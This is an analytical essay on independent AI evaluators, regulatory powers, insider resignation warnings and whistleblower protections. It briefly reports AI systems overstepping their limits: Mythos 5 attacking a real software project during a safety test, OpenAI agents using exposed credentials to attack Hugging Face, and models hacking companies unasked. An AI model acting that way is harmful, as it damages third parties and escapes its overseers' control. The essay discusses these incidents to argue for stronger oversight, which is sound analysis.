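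The European AI Office comes closest to having the powers METR lacks. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to the source code. But the law mainly covers models on the European market, so it is less clear whether the office could inspect a model that a company uses only internally.

The UK AI Security Institute has government money and strong technical staff, but no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so Anthropic was free to skip its review in September. Public ownership doesn't guarantee careful work, since Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during one of the institute's tests.

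A law could address most of Gyges's criticism without replacing METR. It could give approved evaluators a right of entry that only a regulator could withdraw, and let the regulator settle disputes about redactions. The regulator could also collect a fee from every frontier company and assign the evaluators itself, so that no company could choose a friendly one. To limit social ties, the law could require evaluators to rotate between companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every working nuclear plant and moves them after at most seven years, partly so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

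The salaries would be small by the industry's standards. If six companies each had 20 embedded evaluators, and each evaluator cost $500,000 a year, the annual total would be $60 million, or about half a day of Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Finding 120 qualified people would be harder, because AI companies want to hire the same people and can pay them far more.

Evaluators would also have to spend money on security, since anyone who wanted a company's secrets could attack them instead. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from earlier in the year. In March attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in May others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an opening METR had left by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Evaluators who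 could see every company's training methods would be a much more attractive target.

Legal powers also achieve little if nobody uses them in time. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve's supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks. They had seen many of the problems and had the authority to act, but moved too slowly. AI evaluators would face more technical uncertainty than those supervisors did, and companies would press them just as hard not to interrupt profitable work.

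The power to stop training would do the most harm if misused. An evaluator who wrongly halted a large run could delay a company by weeks, and a government could use the power to punish a company it disliked. Lawmakers could reduce both risks by letting evaluators order only a short hold, which the company could challenge in court and which would lapse unless the regulator renewed it. At OpenAI, a monitoring tool flagged the agents' message board on 27 June, 13 days before an agent found the exposed Hugging Face credentials. A two-week hold would have covered that period, and OpenAI would have had to persuade someone outside the company before resuming the test.

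## What a warning from a departing employee is worth

Embedded evaluators can at least tell readers which records they examined. Benton cites no internal records, so readers who can't check what he says about Anthropic have to decide how much to trust him.

### What Benton knew that outsiders did not

An insider can offer inside knowledge and expert opinion. Inside knowledge means facts that outsiders lack, such as the result of an unpublished test. Expert opinion is a judgement about facts that many people have, and it is worth more if the expert has judged similar questions well in the past.

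Benton discloses no confidential facts. He relies on published accounts of the incidents and on public statements by Hubinger and the company heads.

Benton does have inside knowledge of his colleagues. He writes that many of them are "terrified", which a manager is well placed to know and outsiders can't observe. Hubinger and Marks had said much the same in public that week, so readers don't have to rely on him alone. But the staff's fear is evidence of danger only if it rises and falls with the danger, and nobody has tested whether it does.

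His opinion should be most valuable on the supervision of AI systems, which was his job. He writes only that future systems may have capabilities people can't effectively constrain. He doesn't say which methods his team tried, how often they failed or whether they were improving. Even a page about that would have been more useful to outsiders than his forecast for the next few years, a subject on which he has no published record. Readers can't tell whether he had nothing worse to report or had an obligation to Anthropic to stay silent.

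### Who leaves and who stays

Some people will leave AI companies in alarm even if the risk is low. Suppose 10,000 people work at these companies and one in a thousand would quit with a public warning each year, whatever the true risk. The public would then hear roughly ten sincere warnings a year.

Selection can also keep concerns from being heard. Employees who stay at AI companies draw salaries, usually own shares and may have promised not to disclose what they know. Many of the people most worried about AI never applied to work at these companies. The public therefore hears from an unusual group and can't infer much from everyone else's silence.

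An invented example shows how much this matters. A reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk from AI is high. Twenty people lead safety teams, and in a given year each has a 20% chance of leaving with a public warning if the risk is high, and a 10% chance if it is low. They decide independently, except in the last row.

| What the reader learns | Chance that the risk is high |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% |
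| One leader, whom the reader picked in advance, warns | 33% |
| At least one of the twenty warns | 22% |
| Exactly one warns, and the other nineteen were free to speak | 5% |
| Two leaders, picked in advance, warn independently | 50% |
| Two leaders, picked in advance, warn, the second under the influence of the first | 40% |

If a leader picked in advance gives a warning, the odds that the risk is high double from 1:4 to 2:4, because that warning is twice as likely if the risk is high. But most people had never heard of Benton until he gave his warning. The chance that at least one of the twenty leaders would give one is 99% if the risk is high and 88% if it is low, so learning that someone did should barely change the reader's mind. A lone warning could even be reassuring. About four of the twenty should have spoken if the risk were high. If the other nineteen freely chose to stay silent,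 that would be good evidence that the risk is low.

Real safety staff are not that free, and some of them did speak out in September. Nolan observed that Coxon's resignation differed from earlier ones because two people still at Anthropic publicly confirmed some of what he said. Since those two had not left, the objection that only alarmed people leave doesn't apply to them. But they chose to speak, and the public doesn't know how many of their colleagues disagreed. An anonymous survey of everyone who works on safety at the frontier companies would be much better evidence than any number of resignation letters.

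### Two warnings from one circle

The last two rows of the table show why a second warning can count for less than the first. If the second leader decides independently, the odds double again and the reader's estimate rises to 50%. A second leader who has heard the first warning might instead have an 80% chance of joining in if the risk is high, and 60% if it is low. The second warning is then only 1.33 times as likely when the risk is high as when it is low, and the reader's estimate rises to 40%.

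Benton and Coxon are closer to that second case. They worked at the same company and reacted to the same incidents over the summer, and Benton says Coxon's resignation made him want to write sooner. Hubinger managed Benton, so treating Hubinger's 10% and Benton's warning as separate evidence partly counts one judgement twice. Benton's decision to leave is more independent than his essay, because he made it before Coxon posted anything.

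The journalist Josh Marshall, who distrusts the Silicon Valley movement concerned with AI risk, describes David Robinson of OpenAI as an outsider to it in Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*. Robinson joined OpenAI in 2023, sceptical of both AI's boosters and its doomsayers, and came to think that he could not rule out a catastrophe. He led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of the company's launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He resigned after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October.

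A sceptic who changes his mind is more informative than someone who arrived worried. But Marshall fairly cautions that it is hard to work somewhere for three years without absorbing its assumptions. Also, Robinson is not a programmer or data scientist, so he probably relied on his colleagues for much of his technical understanding.

But readers can judge much of what Robinson says without trusting him. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI works by trial and error, looking for problems and then improving its guardrails. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as AI systems become more capable. Readers can compare that claim with the attack on Hugging Face. He wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup prevent one person's mistake from causing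 a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring, according to Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026). Those repairs are sensible, but making them after an attack is still trial and error.

Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February is much weaker evidence. His letter blamed the world's peril on "a whole series of interconnected crises", not just AI or bioweapons. Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation, Listened* mocked its vagueness and noted his plan to explore a poetry degree. The only remark in the letter that bears on Benton's case is that people at Anthropic "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Sharma gave no example, but he wrote this seven months before Coxon and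 Benton spoke out, so he was not echoing them.

Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reported that Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in the same week, over its advertising plans and the risk that ChatGPT could manipulate users. Her complaints are serious, but they aren't about extinction. Anyone who counts departures as a measure of how dangerous AI is should first check what each person was warning about.

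### What Coxon and Benton stood to gain

According to Axios, Coxon forfeited his Anthropic shares by leaving two months before any would have vested. He still owns shares in OpenAI, and could in theory profit if he damaged its main rival. But he criticised OpenAI more harshly than Anthropic, and the slowdown he wanted would have held back both. Giving up the shares is good evidence that he was sincere, but not that he was right, since people also give up money for mistaken beliefs.

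Benton has a professional interest in his argument that outsiders should inspect AI companies, because he was about to join METR, an organisation that does so. If the public accepts the argument, METR will find it easier to raise money and gain access, and his own job will matter more. He disclosed the new job in his first paragraph. Someone who sincerely held these views would be likely to take such a job, so it isn't much reason to doubt him. It is a reason to treat his claim that independent checks would change companies' incentives more carefully than his claim that his colleagues are afraid. He doesn't mention in the essay whether he owns Anthropic shares, which he ought to tell readers if he assesses AI companies for METR.

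### Is the danger an advertisement?

When Coxon and Benton spoke out, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that Nolan reported could approach $2 trillion. Some people suspect that talk of extinction is a sales pitch, because it implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful, which attracts investors. Coxon had anticipated the charge and wrote in his post that this was "not a marketing stunt". *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) records that President Trump went further that month and dismissed the safety warnings as a "hoax".

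The charge fits Coxon badly, because he gave up the shares that the stunt would have made more valuable. The insiders' warnings are also hard to read as advertising. A company selling AI would emphasise what its models can do, but Hubinger wrote that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, and Marks that models from several developers had hacked into real companies without being asked. Those statements would hardly attract a business deciding whether to give Claude access to its customer records. Anthropic's spokesperson responded by praising the company's safeguards, as one would expect if the company thought the warnings could hurt it.

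Executives are easier to suspect of self-interest than people who resign, because executives keep their shares and can choose when to speak. The warnings did not scare investors away from Anthropic's share sale in November, though nobody can say whether they attracted any. Even a self-serving warning can be true. A drug company that advertises the strongest painkiller on the market may be telling the truth, and the drug's strength may also make it dangerous.

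### Leave, or stay and take part

Benton says safety researchers are trapped because they must either leave and let less careful people take their place, or stay and risk taking part in enormous harm.

The argument about replacement is weaker than it looks, because it applies to harm as well as to good. Suppose a researcher's replacement would do 90% as much for safety and 90% as much to speed up the race. By leaving, the researcher takes away only a tenth of their contribution to safety, but also slows the race by only a tenth of what they added to it. For someone so easy to replace, what they could do elsewhere matters more. METR is so small that one experienced person makes a much larger difference there than at a company with thousands of employees.

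The choice between staying and leaving is different for employees who make decisions. A more cautious person among the OpenAI staff who let the hacking test continue in June might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and even a slightly less careful replacement could have let much worse happen. This is a good reason for decision-makers to stay, but only if they are willing to say no and the company listens.

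On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, called on people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. In an open letter to the researchers he trained and others who learned from his work, Bengio (2026) admits that he spent years playing down colleagues' warnings because he wanted to continue the work he loved. He asks researchers whether they are doing the same. He argues that companies' safety efforts are not slowing the race enough, partly because those efforts sometimes conflict with the companies' main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejects the claims that America must get to self-improving AI before China and that each company must get there before its less moral rivals.

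Bengio also has an interest, because he founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. He writes that LawZero and similar groups lack time and "people like you". Like Benton, he may have chosen his work because of his beliefs, but he is recruiting as well as advising.

His appeal also has a practical problem, because it is aimed at people who prioritise safety, and the companies could probably keep up their speed without many of them. If only the careful people left, the race might go on just as fast with fewer precautions. A walkout by researchers like Coxon, who trained the models, would slow it far more. Bengio could reply that safety work also makes models easier to sell. In that case, losing the people who do it would slow the companies somewhat but also leave them with less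 reliable models.

Bengio concedes there are real reasons to stay, above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. Marks, who stayed, explains that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Some of Anthropic's staff work on how Claude behaves even though they think no private company should be in a position to impose such risks on everyone. They can study unreleased models and argue with executives before a decision, whereas most outside critics learn of it afterwards. Anthropic's decision to postpone its next training run suggests that such arguments sometimes succeed, though the public doesn't know who made them.

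Money makes it harder for employees who stay to judge their own situation. An employee with $5 million in company shares loses $250,000 if a delay they recommend lowers the share price by 5%. Some employees have pledged much of their equity to charity, which reduces their personal gain but still gives them a reason to want the company to prosper. Friends may be an even stronger influence, because it is hard for people to conclude that everyone they eat lunch with is doing something terrible. Coxon told Time magazine that his colleagues had an attitude of "almost resignation", accepting the race as a fact and trying to do their own part of it safely.

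Neither staying nor leaving is right for everyone. Staying makes most sense for people who can stop something dangerous and have decided in advance what would make them quit. Those who can't say what would make them quit should take Bengio's question about motivated reasoning seriously.

### What protects people who speak out

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after the press reported it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts the case and describes an open letter that he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed that June. The signatories complained that broad confidentiality agreements silenced them. They also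 said that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because those laws protect people who report crimes and other violations, and the dangers they feared were mostly still legal.

Companies have since relaxed their rules on criticism. In 2024, OpenAI released most former employees from their non-disparagement agreements. Anthropic said that summer it would not enforce the ones it had used, and in October it promised in its safety framework not to use such agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. But a company can withdraw such a promise, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

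California has closed part of the legal gap. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally. The law protects only people whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it probably would not have covered Coxon, who worked on pretraining. It covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company who can act on them, but not posts on X.

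The European Union's whistleblower rules have applied to breaches of its AI Act since August 2026. They can protect someone who goes public about an imminent danger to the public interest, but they are little help to employees in San Francisco. Under American securities law, companies may not use confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, federal law also protects its employees from retaliation for reporting shareholder fraud, which could include lying to shareholders about safety.

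In August, Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to strengthen the proposals it was still considering for a federal AI whistleblower law. Even a good law would leave employees with the problem of proving why they lost their jobs. In January, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a risky product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections were unrelated to the firing.

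Confidentiality agreements also remain in force after an employee leaves. Bot Mutiny relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI parted ways with three safety researchers this year over an alleged leak. Benton can tell the public that AI companies spend too little on safety, but if he published the results of his old team's tests, Anthropic could sue him. The law protects him better if he takes such evidence to officials than if he shares it with the readers he is trying to convince.
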